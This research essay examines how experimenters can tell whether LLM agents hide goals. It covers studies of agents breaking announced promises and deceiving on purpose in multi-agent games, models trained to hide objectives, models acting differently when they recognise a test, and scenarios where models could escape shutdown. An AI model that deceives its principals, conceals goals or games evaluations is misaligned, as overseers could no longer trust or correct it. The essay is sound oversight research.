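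Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the explanations behind 20,428 broken promises and grade how aware the model seemed of breaking its promise. By their count, about half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5-mini and 19 percent for Qwen3-235B, although the two broke promises at fairly similar rates. The researchers conclude that the models mostly pursued payoffs without reflecting on the promise and seldom deceived deliberately. They acknowledge that a model's written explanation may leave out some of its reasoning.

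A high grade is no more reliable as a sign of intent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one broken promise by writing, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". GPT-5.1 gave this explanation the top grade, for strategic awareness. But the researchers had written the announcement, so Claude was giving a motive for a decision it hadn't made.

### Plans and announcements that the agents wrote

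*When Agents Lie* avoids this problem by having the agents write their own promises. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. All five agents used the same model in 18 conditions, and the group mixed two models in another 108. The researchers ran each condition 20 times.

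They classified every turn (one agent's part in one round) by whether the announcement matched the plan and whether the action matched the announcement.

| Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | The study's label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| No | Yes | Intended deceptive |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

When GPT-5.2 agents played Diner's Dilemma, they broke their announcements in 96.7 percent of turns, and almost all of these breaks were premeditated. The agents planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one, and then ordered as planned. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each Llama agent earned about 3 per round, while each GPT-5.2 agent earned 2. Premeditation therefore shows that an agent didn't change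 its mind after announcing, but it is little evidence of the agent's motive.

Measuring the gap between plan and action requires grouping the labels differently. When there are only two options, an agent whose turn is labelled premeditated deception did what it privately planned. The departures from the plan are the impulsive turns and those labelled "intended deceptive", in which the agent planned one thing, announced another and did what it had announced. The table below gives both rates for the groups that used a single model. In the three games with numbers, the rate of departure from the plan is a minimum, because an agent can also plan 5, announce 2 and choose 3, which this count misses.

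| Game | GPT-5.2: broke announcement / departed from plan | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% / 0.1% | 26.7% / 0.5% | 98.4% / 0.6% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% / 5.7% | 19.8% / 4.4% | 87.6% / 5.2% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% / 38.5% | 36.6% / 31.6% | 98.6% / 0.0% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% / 39.0% | 53.8% / 15.1% | 10.1% / 7.3% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% / 46.3% | 61.9% / 35.6% | 65.7% / 9.5% |
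| Weakest Link | 15.3% / 8.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 8.3% |

On average, agents departed from their plans in about 3 percent of turns in the two games whose best choice doesn't depend on the announcements, and in about 20 percent of turns in the other four. We would expect this if agents revise their plans mostly when an announcement affects their best choice. The final prompt also repeated the agent's own plan and announcement, so forgetting is an unlikely cause.

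The pattern might also reflect random variation, because the two options in some of these games can be almost equally good. If each of the other four players volunteers with a probability of about 36 percent, the chance that at least one of them does is 5/6, and an agent can expect the same payoff whether or not it volunteers. Even small random variation could then reverse its choice. In Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is clearly better in a single round, so the same variation would rarely matter. To separate random variation from revision, the researchers would need to ask for the same plan several times and let some agents choose without hearing any announcements.

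### Were the impulsive deviations in the plan?

The main exception to premeditation was GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements were premeditated. Impulsive deviations made up 27.9 percent of all its turns. The rate of broken announcements rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 31 and 38 percent from the fourth round on. *When Agents Lie* suggests that the agents learned not to volunteer as others showed they were willing to.

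"Impulsive" may be the wrong word for this. The planning prompt asked each agent what it intended to do, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others' announcements. The last answer is a contingent plan, but the classification compares only the intended action with the action taken. Suppose an agent plans to volunteer unless another agent offers, announces that it will volunteer, then hears another offer and holds back. The study would classify this as an impulsive deviation even though the agent followed its plan.

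The paper prints no plans from this game, so we can't tell how often this happened, but the payoffs are consistent with it. GPT-5.2 agents averaged −0.73 per round. The group's average is between 0 and 0.8 when at least one agent volunteers and −5 when nobody does, so nobody volunteered in roughly 15 to 26 percent of rounds. Five copies of one model could easily cause this by following the same contingent plan. If two of them offer, each hears the other's offer and both hold back. But five agents that backed out on impulse could produce the same losses.

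Even if these agents followed their contingent plans, holding back was not always sensible. Suppose agents that offer to volunteer back out 29 percent of the time, which is GPT-5.2's overall rate of broken announcements in this game. A single offer is kept 71 percent of the time, below the 5/6 needed to justify holding back. With two independent offers, the chance that at least one is kept rises to about 92 percent, and holding back makes sense. An experimenter would need to score each action against both the agent's stated reaction and the number of offers it had heard.

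The "intended deceptive" turns have a similar problem. Agents announced in a fixed order, and each heard the earlier announcements. An agent might plan to hold back, hear three others decline, and then truthfully announce that it will volunteer. The study's label implies that the agent had meant to lie, but it may only have revised its plan before speaking. Turns with this label made up 18.4 percent of GPT-5.2's total in Volunteer's Dilemma.

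### The agent that speaks last

The speaking order also provides something close to a condition without new information. The last agent has heard everyone else when it announces its choice, so it learns nothing more before it acts, while the first agent still has four announcements to hear. In some mixed groups, the researchers placed one agent among four of another model and had it speak first in some conditions and last in others.

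We can calculate from the published rates how often this agent announced what it planned to do and then did something else. In El Farol Bar, averaged over the six pairings of models, it did so in about 15 percent of turns when it spoke first and 7 percent when it spoke last. In Volunteer's Dilemma, the figures were about 24 and 19 percent.

The drop in El Farol Bar suggests that agents were responding to announcements made after their own. In Volunteer's Dilemma, most of the deviations remained even when the agent announced last. One possibility is that the last speaker heard others offer, decided to hold back, but still announced that it would volunteer. Its change of plan would then be belief-driven revision, and only the announcement would be deceptive.

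These figures are rough. Each comes from a single agent's turns in 20 repetitions per pairing, the published table gives no margins of error, and an agent that speaks first also influences what the others say. A cleaner test would be to save the game just before an agent's final choice, then change or remove the other agents' announcements.

An agent can also respond to information in a way that hurts its own results. In Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that spoke first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. *When Agents Lie* attributes this gap to how the models treat announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, and the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap was even larger when Llama spoke last and had heard every announcement before making its own. The announcements changed Llama's choice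 even though, within a single round, they gave it no reason to change. Llama may have trusted the others to cooperate over the long run, or it may have tended to copy them.

### Announcements, incentives and pressure

The game lasted ten rounds. After each round, agents rated how far they trusted one another, and they saw their own ratings when they planned the next. An agent that breaks its word in one round may have less cooperative partners later, so ordering the cheap dish in a repeated Diner's Dilemma can be sensible if others are likely to do the same in later rounds. The announcements affect what an agent expects others to do, but the agent also has to consider how its own choice will affect future rounds.

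The same difficulty arises in any test that puts an agent under pressure after it has committed to a plan. Suppose the purchasing agent has planned to buy from A, and the manager writes that another agent will take over unless the order goes to B today. The message attaches a new consequence to ordering from A. An agent that minimises cost might pay B 120 once because it expects its replacement to waste much more over the year. That order would not be residual deviation, because the agent has learned something relevant to its stated goal.

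An experimenter can test the parts of such a message separately. Some branches could mention today's deadline without a threat. Others could say that another agent will take over today whichever supplier gets the order, which keeps the bad news but removes the incentive to order from B. If the agent orders from B only when doing so would save its position, the incentive is responsible. If it orders from B in every branch that mentions a takeover, the wording or the general sense of urgency may be enough to explain the choice.

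### Does it matter who wrote the promise?

Results from the Public Goods game give a reason to doubt Shi and colleagues' argument that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. When promises were assigned, GPT-5's choices were consistent with always contributing nothing, and it broke 83 percent of its promises because five of the six possible promises were to contribute something. When GPT-5.2 wrote its own announcements, it broke 97 percent of them in the first round but only 1 percent in the ninth. By then it was earning 5.00, each player's payoff when nobody contributes, so its agents seem to have started announcing that they would contribute nothing and then doing so.

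An agent can appear to act more honestly when it has mainly changed its announcements. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round and 6 percent in the second, which *When Agents Lie* describes as learning towards honesty. But the agents' average payout stayed at about 2, the amount each earns when everyone orders the expensive dish. The agents hardly changed their orders and instead changed their announcements to match them.

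The two studies used different models and different numbers of rounds, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the promise. An assigned promise tests whether the words control the agent's action, while a self-written promise tests whether they predict it. An assigned promise can also require something the agent would never have chosen. An agent can therefore score badly on the first test but well on the second if it promises only what it already intends to do.

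Asking agents for both a private plan and an announcement may also encourage them to make the two differ, which was the concern behind the workshop study described earlier. For the purchasing agent, the safest comparison would use one model and one saved history. Some branches would follow a plan the agent wrote, and others would follow an assigned plan with the same wording.

### Treating a probability as a fact

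Huang and colleagues tested how agents plan when they don't know the layout of their surroundings. In Coin Collector, an agent has to reach a coin in one of nine rooms. It knows which room the coin is in, but not how the rooms connect. If it tries to go through a door that isn't there, the program rejects the move and the agent plans again from where it is.

The researchers compared two ways of planning. A conservative agent relied only on what it had observed and planned as far as the next unexplored room. An aggressive agent filled in the missing connections with assumptions and planned all the way to the coin. Some aggressive agents also received statistics that were accurate across the 100 problems, for example that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83 percent of cases. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

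Aggressive and conservative agents solved similar shares of the problems. Without the statistics, aggressive agents made far more failed attempts and saved few calls to the model. With the statistics, they needed about 40 percent fewer calls than conservative agents. Conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40 percent reduction reflects both the difference in planning and the information. Comparing aggressive agents with and without the statistics better isolates the effect of the information, which made their plans more efficient.

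Huang and colleagues also report that models treated the statistics nearly as facts. This can lead to failed plans even when the statistics are right. If a route depends on four connections, each 83 percent likely and independent of the others, all four exist only 47 percent of the time. An agent that treats each connection as certain will expect to succeed but will probably have to replan. If each change of route counted as a deviation, the agent would look unreliable, even though it had a good reason to change course each time a move was rejected.

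In some of the agents, the model described the map and the goal in a formal planning language, and a separate program worked out the route. The file records the facts the model assumed and the goal it was given. If the route changes while the goal in the file stays the same, the experimenter can look for the cause in the assumed facts. But the method can't detect every alternative goal, because a model whose goal was to avoid the coin could write a false map. There is also no gap between plan and action to study, as with the plan-enforcing programs described earlier.

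The study withholds information before the agent plans, so it shows how information shapes a plan. To test the step from plan to action, an experimenter could save the agent's route and then reveal a connection. The connection would be on the route in some branches and unrelated to it in others.

If the purchasing agent also treated probabilities as facts, its orders could look like favouritism. After a "low" quote that is right only 60 percent of the time, it would expect to pay 90 and order from B, although such a weak quote doesn't justify a switch. With no new information, it would stay with A, because the original odds make B more likely to be expensive and it would treat that as certain. An agent that values giving B the sale at 15 would order from B in both cases, so the experimenter needs the runs with no new information to tell the two agents apart.

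## Can an agent with a different goal look as if it were revising its beliefs?

An agent that treats probabilities as facts can look as if it favours supplier B when it doesn't. Conversely, an agent that does favour B may pass the tests described so far because each of its departures from the plan looks like a reasonable response to new information.

### Conditions that never separate the two goals

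Suppose the agent values a sale to B at 8 instead of 15. With no new information, it treats B's expected price of 111 as 103, so it sincerely plans to buy from A and does so. If it receives an exact quote from B, it buys from B when the quote is 90 and from A when it is 120. An experimenter who used only these messages and an irrelevant notice could not distinguish the agent from a perfect cost-minimiser. Any preference for B worth less than 11 would produce the same orders.

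A diagnostic observation, such as an exact quote of 105, would expose this agent because it treats that price as 97. If an agent still buys from A when B quotes 102, it places an extra value of at most 2 on buying from B, and the experimenter can report that limit with the result.

The limit applies only to the kind of order tested, and some preferences appear only in particular circumstances. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, so that researchers could compare ways of finding them. Some of the models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. An AI investigator rarely noticed this when it questioned the models in ordinary chat. Once it had a tool that made a model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another,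 because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. Similarly, the purchasing agent might favour B only on large orders, which a test with small orders would miss.

An agent may also fail to notice that its goals conflict. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated scenarios in which models could weaken human control over them. In a scenario about escaping a shutdown, several models scored zero without considering escape, because they had not noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short. Their scores don't show what they would do if they noticed. To check whether the purchasing agent notices its conflict, the experimenter can ask separate copies of it whether an order from A would leave B short of its sales target.

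### Waiting for an excuse

Now suppose the agent values a sale to B at 15 and wants to buy from B from the start. It records "buy from A" because the manager would question the other plan, and it orders from B only when it can point to a reason. When it receives no new information, it buys from A, so its residual deviation is zero. After a "low" quote that is right 80 percent of the time, it orders from B and says that B looked cheap. A cost-minimiser would have stayed with A, but the case is so close to the threshold that the order looks like a small miscalculation at worst.

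This agent gives up the sale to B whenever no excuse arrives. Ambiguous news is common in real work, so the agent may rarely lack an excuse. None of the experiments covered so far tested language models for this behaviour, so the worry is based on argument.

The experimenter can respond by giving the agent equally strong evidence in both directions. The odds that B is cheap start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A "low" quote that is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely when B is cheap as when it is expensive, so it multiplies the odds by 4, and an equally reliable "high" quote divides them by 4. If the agent receives one of each, from sources whose mistakes are independent, its probability that B is cheap returns to 0.30. A cost-minimiser that planned to buy from A should therefore still buy from A.

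The agent looking for an excuse needs much stronger evidence to switch back from B. The "low" quote raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71. Because this agent values the sale at 15, it actually prefers B whenever the odds are above 0.2. To bring the odds below that threshold, a "high" quote must divide them by more than 8.6, so it must be right about 90 percent of the time. The agent moved to B on an 80 percent quote that did not justify the move, but an equally reliable quote against B does not move it back.

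An agent that sincerely planned to buy from A, but values a sale to B at 8, would return to A after the two quotes, so the comparison detects insincere plans but not weak preferences.

### Innocent reasons for an unequal response

An agent whose only goal is the lowest cost can still respond unequally to the two quotes, because it may have started from a different probability. Suppose it privately thinks that B is cheap with probability 0.6. It still plans to buy from A, but any "low" quote that is right more than 57 percent of the time will make it switch to B. If it switches after a "low" quote that is right 80 percent of the time, only a "high" quote that is right more than 75 percent of the time will make it switch back.

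Weighting errors unequally has a similar effect. If the agent counts a missed bargain three times as heavily as overspending by the same amount, it moves to B on a 61 percent quote. After an 80 percent "low" quote, it needs a 72 percent "high" quote to switch back.

Neither explanation accounts for an agent that stays with B after two equally reliable, opposite quotes, because its probability and its threshold are then the same as when it planned. This is the main advantage of sending both quotes to the same copy. But the agent must receive both before it can order, because if it has already reserved the part from B and cancelling costs 12, a cost-minimiser should keep the reservation.

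As with deviation rates, the experimenter should compare changes in odds, not percentage points. Starting from 0.30, a "low" quote that is 90 percent reliable raises a perfect reasoner's probability by 49 points, while an equally reliable "high" quote lowers it by only 25, because the probability has less room to fall. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) reports this problem in a test that gave models matched evidence that a patient was getting better or worse. Strong evidence of worsening changed the models' risk estimates by 19.65 points more than strong evidence of improvement. Unequal room to move explained part of the gap for weak evidence but did not explain the larger gaps for moderate and strong evidence. Models can therefore weigh good and bad news unequally in a task where nobody suspects a hidden goal.

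Attachment to an earlier conclusion is harder to rule out. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which new facts can overturn a conclusion, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models in simulated trials discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted stronger earlier evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the effect.

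Reversing the order of the quotes helps distinguish this from favouritism. The experimenter should use 90 percent quotes, since these are strong enough to move a cost-minimiser to B.

| Quotes received before ordering | Probability that B is cheap | Cost-minimiser | Agent that ignores the second quote | Agent looking for an excuse to help B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" only | 0.79 | B | B | B |
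| "Low", then "high" | 0.30 | A | B | B |
| "High", then "low" | 0.30 | A | A | B |

An agent that buys from B in both orders may also be misreading the evidence. If it treats the "high" quote as right only 60 percent of the time, it will put the probability that B is cheap at 0.72, which makes buying from B reasonable. The experimenter can ask separate copies of the agent for this probability. An answer of 0.72 suggests a biased reading, while 0.30 suggests that the agent knows its order is not the cheapest. However, an agent that wants to help B could also lie about the probability.

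Wanting B to be cheap could itself cause the bias. People show a small effect of this kind. In an experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judged which of two urns a signal came from. When one urn paid more, the probability they reported for it rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. A shift of that size would raise the purchasing agent's probability after an 80 percent "low" quote from 0.63 to 0.65, still too low to justify an order from B.

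Swapping the suppliers' roles, as before, would show whether the agent prefers B or generally discounts high quotes. Letting some copies reason at length is also worthwhile, since extended reasoning almost eliminated one type of confirmation bias in the version of Qwen3-32B that *DERELAB* tested.

### When the agent recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that the agent acts as it would on a real order. An agent that suspects it is being tested may instead do what it thinks the examiners want. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's recognition that it is being tested.

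In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that such awareness had increased during a part of OpenAI o3's training that aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) analyses this training further. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests, it stayed at zero.

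More recent figures do not show a clear trend. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found stated awareness in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 percent from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or mention them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind, found by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent, but Opus 4.5 mentioned tests unprompted 11.0 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 only 2.3 percent.

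The figures also depend on what the researchers can read. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of awareness in 5.1 percent of the model's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6 percent of the summaries.

When asked directly, current models distinguish tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge transcripts of both kinds. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model had a 76 to 89 percent chance of rating the test as more test-like, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models may not use this ability unless someone asks them to.

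A model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that tests and ordinary prompts produced different activity in all six open models studied, but the difference barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without saying so in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried reliably predicted the symbol from the model's activity. This result may not apply to agents, because in two agentic tests the model rarely added the symbol even when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated.

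### How awareness affects the plan and the action

If the purchasing agent suspects a test throughout, it may write the plan a cost-minimiser would write and follow it. There is then no gap between plan and action, whatever the agent would do on a real order. If it suspects a test only while planning, perhaps because a list of hypothetical quotes looks artificial, it may write "A" and then order from B. The gap is real, but the question made the plan insincere. If it becomes suspicious only after planning, perhaps because of an odd message, it may keep to a plan it would otherwise have abandoned.

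Awareness of being tested can also create a false difference between conditions. Suppose an agent that favours B orders from it in 80 percent of the runs where it believes the order is real and 5 percent of those where it suspects a test. With no new information, it suspects a test in 30 percent of runs, so it orders from B in 57.5 percent overall. The news that B has met its sales target might seem contrived and lead the agent to suspect a test in 80 percent of runs. Orders from B would then fall to 20 percent, and the experimenter might conclude that the agent cared about the target, even if it favours B for an unrelated reason.

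Schoen and Nitishinskaya give some evidence that awareness can differ between conditions in this way. In one version of a scenario, the instructions told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In another, scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score badly.

It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say awareness influenced how often o3 misbehaved. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the models' answers.

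The experimenter can ask separate copies of the agent in each condition whether they think the situation is a test. If the answers differ between conditions, a difference in orders is hard to interpret. Delivering quotes through the agent's tools may also help. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), stated awareness averaged 0.9 percent when a cue about preferences arrived through a tool and 2.7 percent when it came from the user. This comparison doesn't show whether unstated awareness was also lower.

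Some researchers remove the runs in which a model seems aware of the test, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. This keeps the runs where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. If the UK institute's figures for Opus 4.6 applied to the purchasing agent, removing the 2.3 percent of runs that mention a test would leave most of the aware runs in the data. But the 45.5 percent figure may be too high, because asking a model about a test can make it suspect one.

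### Trying the method on agents with known goals

To measure how often the whole procedure fails, experimenters need agents whose goals they already know. They usually have to build these agents because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown.

The simplest way to give agents different goals is to instruct them. The experimenter tells one group to minimise cost and another to favour B without saying so. A colleague who doesn't know which agents got which instruction then runs the procedure and labels each agent. The experimenter must also check that the instructions worked. If an agent told to favour B never pays extra to do so, it is acting as a cost-minimiser, and the colleague is right to label it as one.

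Training can also give a model a goal without leaving instructions in the transcript. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found the objective.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Averaged across all the tools, it identified the behaviour 51.3 percent of the time in the models that were easiest to investigate and 22.2 percent of the time in the hardest.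 Testing the purchasing agent should be easier because the experimenter already suspects a particular goal.

These results do not give a false-alarm rate, since every model in the set had a hidden behaviour. False alarms are still a concern. One tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, and they often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

### Calculating the error rates

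The false-negative rate is the share of agents with the alternative goal that the procedure clears. The false-positive rate is the share of agents with the stated goal that it flags.

Suppose the experimenter tests 50 agents of each kind and flags 38 of those that favour B and none of the cost-minimisers. The false-negative rate is 12/50, or 24 percent. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but a true rate of up to about 6 percent could still produce no false alarms in 50 agents. As with branches from one history, 50 copies of one model with the same instructions would provide much less information than 50 different agents.

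The experimenter should also include some cost-minimisers that forget information, misread quotes or stick to their first conclusion, because a company will have to tell such agents apart from ones that favour B. If all the cost-minimisers are competent, the experiment will underestimate the false-positive rate.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent either reported the problem or pretended to have succeeded. They tried to predict which it would do from the model's internal activity, before the outcome was visible. Their detector flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs and 48 of 250 honest runs, which gives a false-negative rate of 13.6 percent and a false-positive rate of 19.2 percent.

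In this balanced set, 82 percent of the flagged runs were deceptive. If only 1 run in 100 were deceptive, the same error rates would give about 0.9 correct flags and 19 false alarms per 100 runs, so only about 4 percent of the flagged runs would be deceptive. A procedure for finding agents that favour B would have the same problem if few agents favoured B.

### Does the intention exist when the agent plans?

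The detectors in *Before Agent Tells The Lie* could predict deception in advance, but their scores do not show that the agent intended it from the start. Using only the activity from the first step, the detectors averaged 51.2 percent on the measure used in *EvalDetectBench*, which is close to guessing. After ten steps, they averaged 80.0 percent. They scored 90.4 percent seven steps before the deception became visible, but an agent may already have been working for some time by then.

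The weak result at the first step doesn't rule out an early intention either. The researchers trained the detectors on activity from longer stretches of each run and did not retrain them for the first step, so the detectors could have missed an intention that looked different then. The agent also may not have discovered the broken tool or missing file yet, in which case it had nothing to lie about.

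Changing the internal activity that the detector relied on made 121 of the 216 flagged deceptive runs honest, which suggests that this activity influences behaviour. But the researchers labelled runs by what the agent did and say that their signals are not direct evidence of intent. An experimenter could study intention at planning time by recording the internal activity of agents with known goals while they write their plans, then checking whether it predicts their orders better than the plans do.

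### Why success on constructed agents may not transfer

An agent instructed to favour B can read its goal in the transcript. A goal that emerged during training may not be written there, and may affect orders only in circumstances that the experimenter did not test. A procedure that works well on instructed agents could therefore fail to detect such a goal.

Training a goal into a model can also change the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding questions such as whether to buy a car. The training had taught the models to give one-word answers, so one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Such a model could hardly write a useful plan. On average, the models kept 85.7 percent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7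 percent of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Another training method taught the same kind of rule with much less damage.

Damage to a model's general ability can make an investigation method look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues found that one tool for reading internal activity recovered the hidden rules better when models had kept more of their general ability. Narrow training can also make a method look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to investigate than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely, because the training changed only a small part of each model's internal activity. Since the error could go in either direction, the experimenter should build agents in several ways and report the error rates for each separately.
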